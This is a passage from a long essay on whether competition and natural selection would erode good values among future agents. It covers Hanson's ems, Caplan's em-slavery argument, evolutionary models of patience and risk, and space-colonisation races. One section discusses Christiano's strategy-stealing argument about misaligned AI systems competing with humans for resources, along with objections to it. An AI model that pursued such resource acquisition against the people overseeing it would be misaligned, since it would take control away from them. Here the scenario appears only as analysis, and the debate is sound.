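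The auditor is the most speculative part of this reply. An audit works when the client knows what to look for, and it's hard to see how anyone could certify that a colleague's next idea will be original. Agents might still judge that through conversation and long acquaintance. But Bostrom's point about worthless displays doesn't depend on auditors. Selection could preserve showing off in forms that people today wouldn't value, and an unconscious performer could presumably signal as well as a conscious one. Even Hanson, who is far more optimistic about uploads, expects them to put less effort into showing off than people do now.

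### Extinct or outnumbered

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake *eudaemonic agents*. Competitors might take over their resources until these agents died out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling. Bostrom doubts they could protect their property from stronger rivals forever. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use.

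Eudaemonic agents could keep the solar system under secure property rights while their rivals reach every other star in the galaxy first. The rivals would have taken nothing from them. But the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so if worthwhile lives could have filled it, nearly all of that opportunity would be lost. This would be an existential catastrophe that curtails potential without annihilating anyone.

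Eudaemonic agents can still gain resources while their share of the total falls. Bostrom says later in the paper that the goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to stop that total from falling to zero. Unconscious robots that owned property could help increase it. If eudaemonic agents would hold 100 units of resources without the robots, but 5% of 10,000 units with them, the robots make them five times richer. The shrinking share is a disaster only when rivals take what eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had. Even then, someone who sees no loss when a star never supports good lives will disagree with Bostrom and think that only extinction is a disaster.

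### The dispute over *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world that resembles Bostrom's second scenario, and he doesn't think it would be terrible. He calls an upload an "em", short for brain emulation. According to the book's introduction, wages are so low that most ems work at least half their waking hours and can barely afford to exist. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and they love their work. At any one time, most ems are temporary copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. The era may last only a year or two in human time, but it seems like millennia to typical ems, which run about a thousand times faster than humans.

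Hanson calls our time the "dream time" because people are now rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander borrowed the phrase in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about "multipolar traps", in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. In a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Alexander says that art, science, philosophy and love can flourish now because we are unusually safe from these traps. He expects new technology to create more chances to sacrifice values for an advantage. He thinks capitalism and democracy have protected us because they depend on human values, but he expects that dependence to end and doubts that we can coordinate well enough to prevent it. Hanson also expects the dream time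 to end, but he is much less gloomy about what follows.

In *Book Review* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives an example of how this process might end. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms, because this is profitable. Later, its shareholders are banks that seek only to grow, and its customers are companies that haul raw materials to other companies. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep expanding without benefiting anyone. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he bases on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, and he regards the age of em as an early stage of it.

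Alexander expects employers to speed this process up by adjusting ems' minds. They could apply the effects of stimulants to selected parts of the brain without worrying about a body, and give a higher dose to any em that began to daydream. A boss might also control an employee's reward centre, which Alexander considers a more abject condition than slavery. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and one with no people in it. If Alexander is right, the conscious drudges Bostrom describes could end up much like Bostrom's mindless modules.

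Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimates how well existing minds work. Breaks make people more productive even when they're already motivated. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form and maintain relationships that are useful at work. These habits arose because they once helped people compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse them more often than discard them. He can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era.

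Hanson also says he offers no long-term assurances. His defence concerns the early em era, while Bostrom's outsourcers appear only after researchers have learned to take minds apart and recombine them. Hanson could be right about the first ems and Bostrom about their successors, who might arrive soon after. Alexander's worry is more immediate, because changing a dose or a reward doesn't require understanding the whole brain.

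### Slaves, or nobody at all

Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He argues that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human either. Humans will at first choose which brains to copy, and self-interest will lead them to choose docile ones. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave such workers is that an employer doesn't know what they can do. With ems, the employer can find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten the rest with terrible pain if they do worse. Caplan expects human control to last because docile ems are unlikely to rebel.

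Caplan nevertheless calls this a great outcome. He doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so in his view nobody would suffer, and humans would be fabulously rich. His earlier slogan, on Econlib in 2011, was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who thought that a growing population makes people better off. If Caplan is right about consciousness, humans would still be there to enjoy his world, unlike Bostrom's uninhabited society. But if ems are conscious, his world is arguably worse than Bostrom's drudgery, since the workers live under threat of torture.

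He is much more worried about ems with human-like minds. On Econlib (2016), he pointed out that a small risk of conflict in each em generation becomes a large risk over a human lifetime. At a thousand times human speed, a 25-year generation passes in about nine days, and 100 generations pass in two and a half years. A 1% risk per generation would compound to about 63% over that time.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows aren't remotely robot-like, and that he had found no research suggesting that tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. He also noted that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. But in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* he accepted that plantation slaves plausibly produced more when their owners threatened them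 with pain. (The economist Bradley Hansen thought this review of the literature was too quick. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of its statements simply wrong.)

Hanson's evidence is limited because no employer today can test a worker's copies to destruction. But Caplan's employers would have trouble supervising their ems, a problem a reader raised under his post. An owner who checks on a typical em once a day leaves it alone for nearly three years of its own time, so close supervision would fall to other ems, who might sympathise with the workers. Caplan's argument seems better suited to short, uniform tasks than to managing a large company.

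### Is a life near subsistence worth living?

In defense of the ems, Hanson argues that although a poor em struggles to pay for hardware, energy and cooling, it needn't feel hunger, cold or illness and can live in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most ems also remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. Hanson thinks people are wrong to describe the usual lives of foragers and farmers as hells. If he's right, a low income doesn't by itself make a life worthless, though he grants that being rich can be good.

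Hanson has also used the example of Jiro, a celebrated sushi master. Jiro spends most of his time at work, so Hanson doubts that being poor would make much difference to his quality of life if he had enough to eat and stayed warm and healthy but could afford few luxuries. When readers discussed the example on Overcoming Bias, one of them, a moderate libertarian, found the wider scenario morally awful. He thought capitalism has had good results partly because nobody can mass-produce people, a limit on reproduction that Bostrom expects uploading to remove.

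Survey data in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) show that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view of it that some others have. This doesn't settle whether ems living in poverty would have lives worth living, because present-day poverty often brings hunger and disease, which ems would escape, and a person can be dissatisfied with a life that is still well worth living.

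Alexander concedes that it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he argues that people value more than contentment and security, and points out that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. Hanson advises readers to look at the em era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. But employers will have copied the people who like that life, so the residents' approval is poor evidence that anyone else should want it.

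The ems' happiness could still be real, as ours can be even though selection shaped what we enjoy. An em absorbed in difficult work among friends has several of the things on Bostrom's list, whatever it earns, while an em that can't think about anything except its task has almost none of them, even if it never complains. Low wages don't turn the first em into the second, but they leave it too poor to keep any part of its life that makes it less competitive.

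## What would long selection make future agents want?

Long selection would probably make future agents patient, wary of dangers that threaten all their kin at once, and keen to expand. These predictions come mostly from economists, who ask which way of making decisions leaves the most descendants and assume that agents who decide that way have replaced the rest. Their models leave out friendship and art, and some of their assumptions may not hold in the far future.

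### Patience

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows to the largest size its environment can sustain. Each generation can consume what it has or save some of it for the next. Families that save too little leave their descendants poor, while those that save too much spend so much on maintaining their capital that every generation has less to live on. Selection favours the saving rate in between, which economists call the golden rule, because it keeps consumption as high as it can stay in every generation. People who follow it behave as if they gave the wellbeing of every later generation the same weight as their own.

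The model only describes how people save, which need not reflect deep concern for the future. It also fits present behaviour badly. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) notes that savings rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden rule level, though rates in Asian countries come closer.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers got a less patient result in 1994 by taking sexual reproduction into account. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, assumed that human preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation that changed them could spread. He then considered a mother who gives something up so that her daughter benefits one generation later. The daughter shares only half her genes, so selection favours the sacrifice only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. If the population is growing, the benefit has to be larger still,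 because one extra birth makes up a smaller share of a larger population. At the break-even point, with an interest rate i, a generation of T years and population growth g:

e^(iT) = 2 × e^(gT), so i = (ln 2) / T + g

Human populations barely grew for most of prehistory, so Rogers set the population growth rate, g, to zero. Using Taiwan's generation length in 1906, 28.9 years, he got an interest rate of 2.4% a year, which he thought was reasonably close to real long-term rates. He also predicted that young adults would be the least patient. For example, a woman of 20 would value a benefit to her survival that arrives when she is 40 at about 53% of its face value.

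Later work casts doubt on these details. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, accepted his basic insight but showed that his equilibrium needn't arise, so the figure of 2% doesn't follow. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that impatience is probably U-shaped across age, whereas Rogers concluded that it peaks in early adulthood.

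The difference between the 1990 and 1994 models matters more for the far future than either model's fit with present behaviour. Hansson and Stuart assumed that offspring are genetically identical to their parents. Rogers called this unrealistic, and for humans it is, but it would be roughly true of uploads that copy themselves. If the daughter is a perfect copy, the 2 in the equation becomes 1, the ln 2 term disappears, and only population growth is left. After ten generations without growth, Rogers's human would give a benefit to a descendant about a thousandth of its present weight, and the upload would give it full weight. This is why the successors that Hanson guessed at in 1997 were both patient and asexual. (He credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, but it matches Rogers's result.)

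Even copies might not be perfectly patient. Robson and Samuelson found in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009) that when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting the future at the population growth rate plus the death rate. When survival rates are uncertain for everyone at once, it favours discounting faster.

### Risks that everyone shares

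Suppose a lineage can either grow by a guaranteed factor of 1.5 each generation or take an even chance of tripling or halving. The gamble has the higher average growth factor, (3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75. Whether selection favours it depends on whether all members win or lose together.

If each member's luck is independent, about half the members of a large gambling lineage do well in any generation and half do badly. The lineage grows by a factor of very nearly 1.75 per generation and outgrows the cautious one, which grows by a factor of 1.5. But if the risk is shared, as with a drought that strikes everyone, the whole gambling lineage triples or halves. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the cautious lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The gamblers' typical growth factor per generation is then the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

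| Choice | Typical growth per generation | Typical growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain growth | 1.5 | 3,300 times |
| Gamble with shared risk | 1.22 | 58 times |
| Gamble with independent risk | 1.75 | 73,000 times |

Gamblers who all face the same risk can still get lucky. After 20 generations, they have about a 13% chance of being ahead of the cautious lineage, which requires at least 13 good generations. After 100 generations, that chance is about 1%.

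Lewontin and Cohen published the general rule in 1969, according to *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021). Long-run growth equals the arithmetic mean when risks are independent and the geometric mean when they are shared. Robson and Orr (2021) argue that selection should therefore have made people more averse to shared risks, which may help explain why people invest so little in the stock market.

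*Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) shows that a gamble's long-run growth is higher than its arithmetic mean if the children of successful parents tend to be successful too. In the example, growth would be above 1.75 and would approach 3 as this tendency became stronger, because the successful branches would soon make up nearly the whole lineage. Selection would then favour trying many different ways of life, most of which fail.

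The effect of selection on risk-taking is less clear in small populations. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* reports simulations in which one strategy always earned 10 and another earned 5 or 15 with equal probability. The safe strategy took over in 53% to 56% of runs, although both strategies earned the same on average. But *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* finds that risky preferences emerge when more types compete in a finite population. Selection therefore doesn't always make agents cautious, though the difference between shared and independent risks seems to hold for large populations over long periods.

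### The race for empty stars

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson cites Hansson and Stuart's paper to support the idea that competition pushes space colonists to grow as fast as they can. Those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) turned this idea into a mathematical model.

Ships land at star systems, build up colonies and launch more ships. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change. Each colony decides for itself how long to stay, how many ships to build, and how fast and tough to make them.

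Suppose two of the ships launched from each frontier system survive to found colonies. The number of frontier colonies then doubles every generation. Some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, lose more ships, and still grow in number while pulling ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would become the new frontier, and others could overtake them in the same way. This stops only when each frontier colony loses all but one of its ships on average (for example, 999,999 out of a million), because colonists who went any faster would die out.

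Colonists at the frontier would therefore come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". They would have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the colonization wave, but would not invest in the comfort of anyone living in the systems they pass through. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

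He expects colonists to be nearly neutral about the loss of a single ship, because ships far apart face largely independent dangers and many of them carry the same dispositions. He thinks this approximation is more doubtful for dangers that affect a whole region, such as a gamma-ray burst. Spreading out turns many shared risks into independent ones, so a species living in thousands of systems could reasonably take gambles that would be reckless on one planet.

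How much this would matter for far-future values depends on what happens behind the frontier, where most of the colonised volume would eventually be. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry to catch up rather than build stable, long-lasting civilisations. But Hanson notes that he didn't model changes in colonists' preferences. He thinks his most serious omission is slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences, who might live on resources that grew too slowly to interest the first wave. Colonists who wanted to stay and build something could still inherit a great deal of what the first wave left behind.

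### Wanting descendants for their own sake

Colonists in the 1998 model might still love exploration or glory and expand for that reason. In his 2021 post *On Evolved Values*, Hanson goes further and predicts that, with enough more evolution, our descendants will know abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

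Hanson starts from the fact that selection rewards behaviour. Humans have a "big mess of opaque habits and desires" that led their ancestors to reproduce in the environments they lived in. In a new environment these desires can fail to lead to reproduction, as low birth rates in rich countries show. An agent that knew its aim was to have descendants could work out how to do so in any environment. Hanson therefore thinks agents with this abstract aim would do better in diverse and changing environments, whether our descendants are biological or artificial.

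The argument is weaker where environments stop changing. If a love of children and hard work already leads to the best behaviour, replacing it with an abstract desire for descendants brings no advantage, and selection can't favour one of two agents that act alike. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* itself assumes that technology has stopped changing. Colonists would still meet different kinds of star systems, but might handle them with habits that had worked many times before.

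Hanson also warns against thinking that something is winning because it is growing now. Suppose someone works to spread the colour purple. If the habits that make people promote purple leave fewer descendants than rival habits, purple will eventually stop spreading and probably decline. He says the same of altruism. A person who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own line's reproduction helps people now, but makes future bridge-builders rarer. However, the habit could spread by imitation, as celibacy does in religious orders that keep recruiting.

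In a note added the same evening, Hanson conceded that there may be many equilibria, and that in one of them maximising reproduction might also maximise some other set of values. For example, if colonies accepted newcomers only from communities that treated their members well, good treatment would help a community spread. He doubted that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long, and thought the equilibrium might drift towards other values. Even if he is right, the concession weakens the original prediction a good deal, because what agents come to value besides reproduction could depend on which equilibrium they reach first.

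*More On Evolved Values* revises the prediction in another way. Hanson now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to manage how the rest of the mind appears to others. On some level, an agent may know that it only wants long-term influence, but its conscious mind would be foolish to announce this. It does better to declare values that impress people and show which allies the agent means to support. Different coalitions need different values to set themselves apart, so declared values would stay varied, and agents would still hold things sacred. Hanson concludes that evolved values may be closer to ours than he had thought.

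This is only moderately reassuring. An agent that praises fairness in public and pursues descendants in private will abandon fairness when nobody is looking. But Hanson notes that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from its declared values without looking like a hypocrite. If agents could inspect one another's minds, as uploads perhaps could, actually valuing fairness might be the easiest way to appear to value it.

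One reader of the post asked what evolved agents would want to reproduce. Nobody would be pleased to have a million children who were mindless frogs, so a parent must already value something that makes a child count as its own. Selection would favour agents whose idea of a descendant matched whatever went on to spread, and that idea could include very little. It needn't include consciousness, for instance, if unconscious descendants spread just as well.

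### Would concern for suffering survive?

Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, makes a narrower prediction. He imagines two groups competing to settle space. One values pleasure and wants to avoid suffering, while the other, which he calls positive utilitarians, values pleasure and disvalues nothing. The first group would expect to cause some suffering if it expanded without caution, so it spends time and resources on preventing it and on deciding whether to expand at all. The second group has no reason to hesitate and gets further. All else equal, the civilisations that expand most would therefore care little about suffering.

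Concerned agents might avoid this handicap by strategy-stealing, that is, by expanding as fast as their rivals and dealing with suffering afterwards. Buhler answers that preventing some kinds of suffering can't be postponed. Agents have to prepare for conflicts with other civilisations before they meet them, and programs that help with colonisation might suffer while it is under way. Agents who care about suffering also have more reason to spend resources on safeguards early, because they have more to lose if their values drift or someone tampers with them. If they joined their rivals to make them more careful, he expects that those who pressed hard for caution would lose their positions because they slow the project down.

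Buhler thinks the same pressure would act on aliens. If it is strong, human and alien civilisations that expand a long way would end up with similar values, and people would have less reason to prefer that humans rather than aliens settle space. He thinks it almost trivially true that the effect exists, but he is deeply uncertain about its size, which matters most. A group that spends 1% of its resources on preventing suffering would be at a much smaller disadvantage than one that spends half.

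A commenter, Will Aldred, described one way the prediction could fail. Agents desperate to prevent suffering might deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that nobody could stop once it began. This would destroy everything, including the positive utilitarians and the agents who triggered it. The scenario depends on very speculative physics, but it shows that the most expansive values wouldn't necessarily win against opponents who would prefer that nothing exist.

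### What the predictions take for granted

These predictions hold only if agents differ in their values and pass them on faithfully. Suppose a desire to expand gives its holders 1% more children than everyone else, but 2% of those children lose it. While the desire is rare, the ratio of holders to everyone else changes each generation by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so their share falls even though selection favours them. Rogers admitted that a model of natural selection predicts less well where people learn their preferences from others, though he thought the loss might be small. Digital copying could make inheritance almost perfect, but it could also remove the variation that selection requires, as it would if every colonist were an exact copy with the same values.

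Selection also needs many generations. If caution about suffering slows a group's growth so that its size relative to a careless group falls by 1% each generation, its relative size will still be 90% of what it was at the start after ten generations, but only about 1/23,000 after a thousand. The number of generations could depend on how far ships can fly. *Space races* points out that settlement in Hanson's model proceeds by short hops, which leave time for many generations. Ships that could cross very long distances would need only a few, and the values of whoever launched them might arrive almost unchanged. Competition could still continue within each region after it was settled.

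A stable authority would interfere with selection more directly. Hanson (2008) wrote that what our descendants are like will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. In the 1998 model nobody coordinates, because nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier. Wei Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could enforce them. Hanson (1998) replied that enforcement would slow the colonization wave, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead of the wave would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. So an authority would have to stop such colonists early or control who could build the ships.

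*On Evolved Values* treats government as part of the environment that does the selecting. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it, and under an autocrat it favours those who win the autocrat's favour. In both cases, those selected would want influence or favour only as a means to having descendants. That seems right for a government that rewards loyalty or good behaviour. But if a government could examine minds and let only people who valued fairness for its own sake have children, that value would spread. The result would then depend on whether the government kept its own values under pressure from everyone who stood to gain by changing them.

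## Can agents with good values keep up?

Agents with good values can probably keep up with most rivals if they are patient. They can grow exactly as a ruthless competitor would, and later use the resources they gain for what they value. This is called strategy-stealing. If it works, selection need not remove play, love or concern for others. But the agents have to keep their values while they wait, and some rivals might grow in ways that nobody with other aims would want to copy.

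### Growing first and spending later

Suppose that two agents start with equal wealth and each can grow by 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its growth on things it values, such as music and friendship, so it grows by 4.5% a year. After n years, its wealth as a fraction of its rival's is:

(1.045 / 1.05)ⁿ

This comes to 62% after 100 years, 9% after 500 and less than 1% after 1,000. If the second agent had spent nothing for 500 years, it would hold as much as its rival. Spending early also gets it less of what it values, because its spending over the 500 years plus what it still holds totals only about a tenth of what it would have had by waiting.

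But an agent has to stop waiting eventually, because one that puts off music forever lives just like one that doesn't care for it. If competition never eases, there may never be a safe time to start spending resources on music.

Carl Shulman, who writes about long-term risk, argued in 2012 that a race to settle space would end. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes, which must carry a huge amount of information to navigate, make fuel and copy themselves. Shulman estimated that an instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add one part in a billion to this information and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the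 Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would affect the race far more than this delay.

This tiny handicap would matter little because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to reach. Shulman put the reachable ones within a small number of billions of light-years, so the race would end long before the faster probes could surround the slower ones, as they eventually would in endless space. The Eudaimonians would burn resources to stay at the frontier, as Hanson's colonists do, but they would have less reason to as the empty systems ran out, and they could keep the last ones to live in. Shulman thought an even split of the reachable universe could be half as good as having only Eudaimonians, if nobody wasted any of it.

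Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work for a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another reader worried that the probes themselves might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman answered that the probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for the computation that might produce feelings, and the reader conceded that he had been somewhat too pessimistic. If the race did cause large-scale suffering, though, Buhler's point would still apply, since nothing the Eudaimonians did with their resources afterwards would prevent it.

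### Does selection favour selfishness?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, extended the argument beyond space in 2013. He wrote that evolution "does not actually seem to favor self-interest at all" (quoted in Tomasik 2013, *The Future of Darwinism*). Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

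History seems to show the opposite, and Christiano gave two explanations. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so a creature that likes acquiring things acquires more than one that acquires them only as a means to something else. People also can't copy their values faithfully. Children form their own values, and a charitable foundation hires from the same pool as everybody else, so its values drift back towards that pool's. If agents could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values, neither explanation would apply. Selection would then favour those who care most about the distant future, whatever they want it to contain.

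Christiano was fairly optimistic about what such people want. He thought that people's hopes for the far future are more generous than their everyday desires, partly because they reason about the far future in ways that win them praise. By his own values, he expected a compromise among humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse than following those values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also expected altruists to create most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to bring large, happy populations into existence. He admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

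Tomasik accepts that altruism may survive but expects it to remain a minority value. Much present-day kindness comes from emotions that selection could weed out, which would leave only strategic altruists to compete with corporations, governments and rich people who are also strategic. He doubts that caring about what happens a million years from now helps anyone displace a corporation that plans shrewdly over a shorter period. Rich egoists can invest in whichever technologies will matter most, and egoists who expect to live for billions of years have as much reason as any altruist to think far ahead. He is wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it's often easy to devise convincing ones for opposite conclusions. As a starting guess, he expects the future balance between egoists and altruists to look something like the balance among powerful people today.

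Tomasik also distinguishes cooperation among the powerful, which benefits those who cooperate and will probably increase, from compassion for those who can't return a favour, such as animals. He thinks this compassion will probably fade if Hanson is right that Malthusian conditions will return. Even perfect strategy-stealing wouldn't help much, because it lets agents keep only the share they start with. If compassionate agents begin with 1% of the world's resources, they end with 1%.

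### Can people copy a strategy they don't understand?

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then act as if she were the second player and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players can make the same moves.

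Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), applied this reasoning to AI. Suppose that AI systems with goals people don't share control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry every group should end up with as much as they do. Humans would keep 99% of the future. (He credited this argument to Jessica Taylor.)

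The symmetry no longer holds if humans care less about the long term than the AI systems do. If humans put only a tenth of their resources into shaping the distant future, while the AI systems put in everything, humans invest 9.9 units against the AI systems' 1 and end up with about 91%. If humans put in a hundredth, they end up with about half. Christiano accepted that this may give the AI systems a one-time advantage, but he didn't think it changed the basic dynamics. Wei Dai found this too glib, because even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, and he seems to have been right, given these numbers.

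Dai also argued that people can't steal a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. They could ask an AI system of their own for help, but if it deferred to their mistaken wishes, it would repeat their mistakes. Christiano had a less demanding arrangement in mind, in which the owner asks for influence she can later use however she wants, and the system works out how to get it while she stays in control. He added that people might also fail by handing their resources to an AI system with different goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

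### The cost of keeping one's values

Agents who value hard work will gain more than agents who value leisure, unless those who value leisure have the self-control to work just as hard now and rest later. But this strategy assumes that they can ensure, without using any resources, that their future selves and successors will still want leisure. An agent that is glad for any successor of its own to have power doesn't need to check what its successors value.

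People already face this problem. Some donate to charity while young because they fear losing the desire to give, although they might have more to give if they invested the money first. Some religious people avoid learning things that could shake their faith. Countries have taken the risk of founding colonies that might break away. Some colonies that did so became extremely influential, so their founders had a large effect on the world without controlling it.

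Even a small reduction in growth adds up. Suppose that checking its successors reduces a careful agent's growth by 1%, so that it grows by 4.95% a year while a careless rival grows by 5%. The careful agent will hold 79% as much as its rival after 500 years, and 9% as much after 5,000. By then the rival's indifference to what its successors want will have spread, but those successors may want things that the original rival would have hated.

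Shulman thought that values would drift far less in computers than in animals, because machines can compare spare copies of their data and correct errors. That protects an agent that copies itself exactly, but not one that has to redesign its own mind to stay competitive, since it can't use error correction to check whether a new kind of mind will want the same things. The burden of checking new designs would therefore be greatest while better ones keep appearing. If there were eventually little left to improve, agents could go back to exact copying and the burden would almost disappear.

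Selection also favors stable values to some extent, because agents that make successors like themselves leave more successors like themselves. Values might therefore end up moderately stable. In that case, building an AI system to win the competition first and serve human values afterwards would be risky, because it would have to keep that aim through many successive redesigns. But the universe would also be less likely to end up devoted to a single arbitrary goal. One proponent of this view compares the outcome to a future run by an unknown alien species and guesses that it would be a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

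### Rivals that only want to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete, thinks people often confuse several different problems. Biological humans will almost certainly be uncompetitive as workers once technology is advanced enough. Human values could still compete, because people can direct work without doing it themselves. For example, parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being strong themselves.

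It may also be harder to make AI systems pursue good goals than other goals. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that somebody has solved it. Some competitions, such as arms races, would still be multipolar traps. He is fairly hopeful about these, since all the participants would like to stop and better technology may help them make agreements they can trust. The AI 2027 forecast, for example, describes rival American and Chinese AI systems designing a joint successor whose overriding aim is to enforce their treaty.

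He is more worried about competitors whose values themselves give them an advantage. An AI system that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, loses paperclips if it burns galaxies to travel faster, so it and a utilitarian would both gain by agreeing to slow down. An agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume, might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster without losing anything it values. It would have no reason to accept a truce, or to limit its weapons if it liked building them.

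The Eudaimonians could burn galaxies too, as Shulman suggested, but this might destroy most of the matter they wanted to use for happy lives. If both sides had to burn 90% of each galaxy's usable matter to keep up, and the Eudaimonians ended up with half the galaxies, they would have only 5% of the original usable matter left. Whether speed would require burning this much depends on the physics of space travel, which Carlsmith says he isn't an expert in.

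He lists several other disadvantages that good agents might have:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only agents who object to these things would count as a cost.
- They may have to protect something fragile, such as biological humans.
- They may spend more on preventing their values from drifting.
- Other values may be easier to persuade people of.
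- They may stop to reflect while a rival presses on with a plan that it would itself reject if it thought about it.

People sometimes answer the second worry by pointing to the success of liberal societies. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of evidence covers only a small sample of possible political arrangements.

A questioner pointed out that many of these disadvantages could fall on bad agents too. A cruel agent may have rules it won't break or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith accepted that choosing whichever rival would do best against good agents was a bit of a cheat, and he took some comfort that real competition may never produce that rival. But agents can gain an advantage without becoming complete locusts, and he thinks there is a steady pressure towards wanting power for its own sake.

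The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing strong, perhaps by banning people from creating them or by limiting reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on locust-like values, but he finds such measures frightening. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for more control imagine the version they would like, he warns, but they may get tyranny, incompetence or a world that no longer learns anything.

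How much constraint is worthwhile depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be, which Carlsmith thinks people may exaggerate. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He is less confident that it would contain pleasure, and he notes that cooperation among the strong needn't include kindness to the weak. He still thinks that unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that nobody should simply let it happen given that risk.

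### How much would be lost?

A commenter on the talk thought that Carlsmith was too worried about locusts. The commenter was about 80% confident that whoever reached resources first could defend them cheaply, and so estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value:

expected loss = (80% × 0) + (20% × everything) = 20%

This treats the loss as either zero or total. It also presumably assumes that locusts start out rare. If locusts launched half of the first probes, they could keep about half of the galaxies, since good defences would protect them just as effectively as anyone else.

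The same commenter gave several reasons the estimate could be too low. The most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they would be too large to dodge attacks. The commenter also put the chance that somebody could cause vacuum decay at around 40%. If somebody could, an agent with few resources could destroy everything unless others were watching everywhere. A race to launch probes might also favour people who didn't stop to reflect, and nobody could call the probes back. Nobody has fought a war between star systems, so there is very little evidence for checking any of these numbers. Carlsmith says he is surprised by how confident people are that defenders would win.

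### Could competition produce good values?

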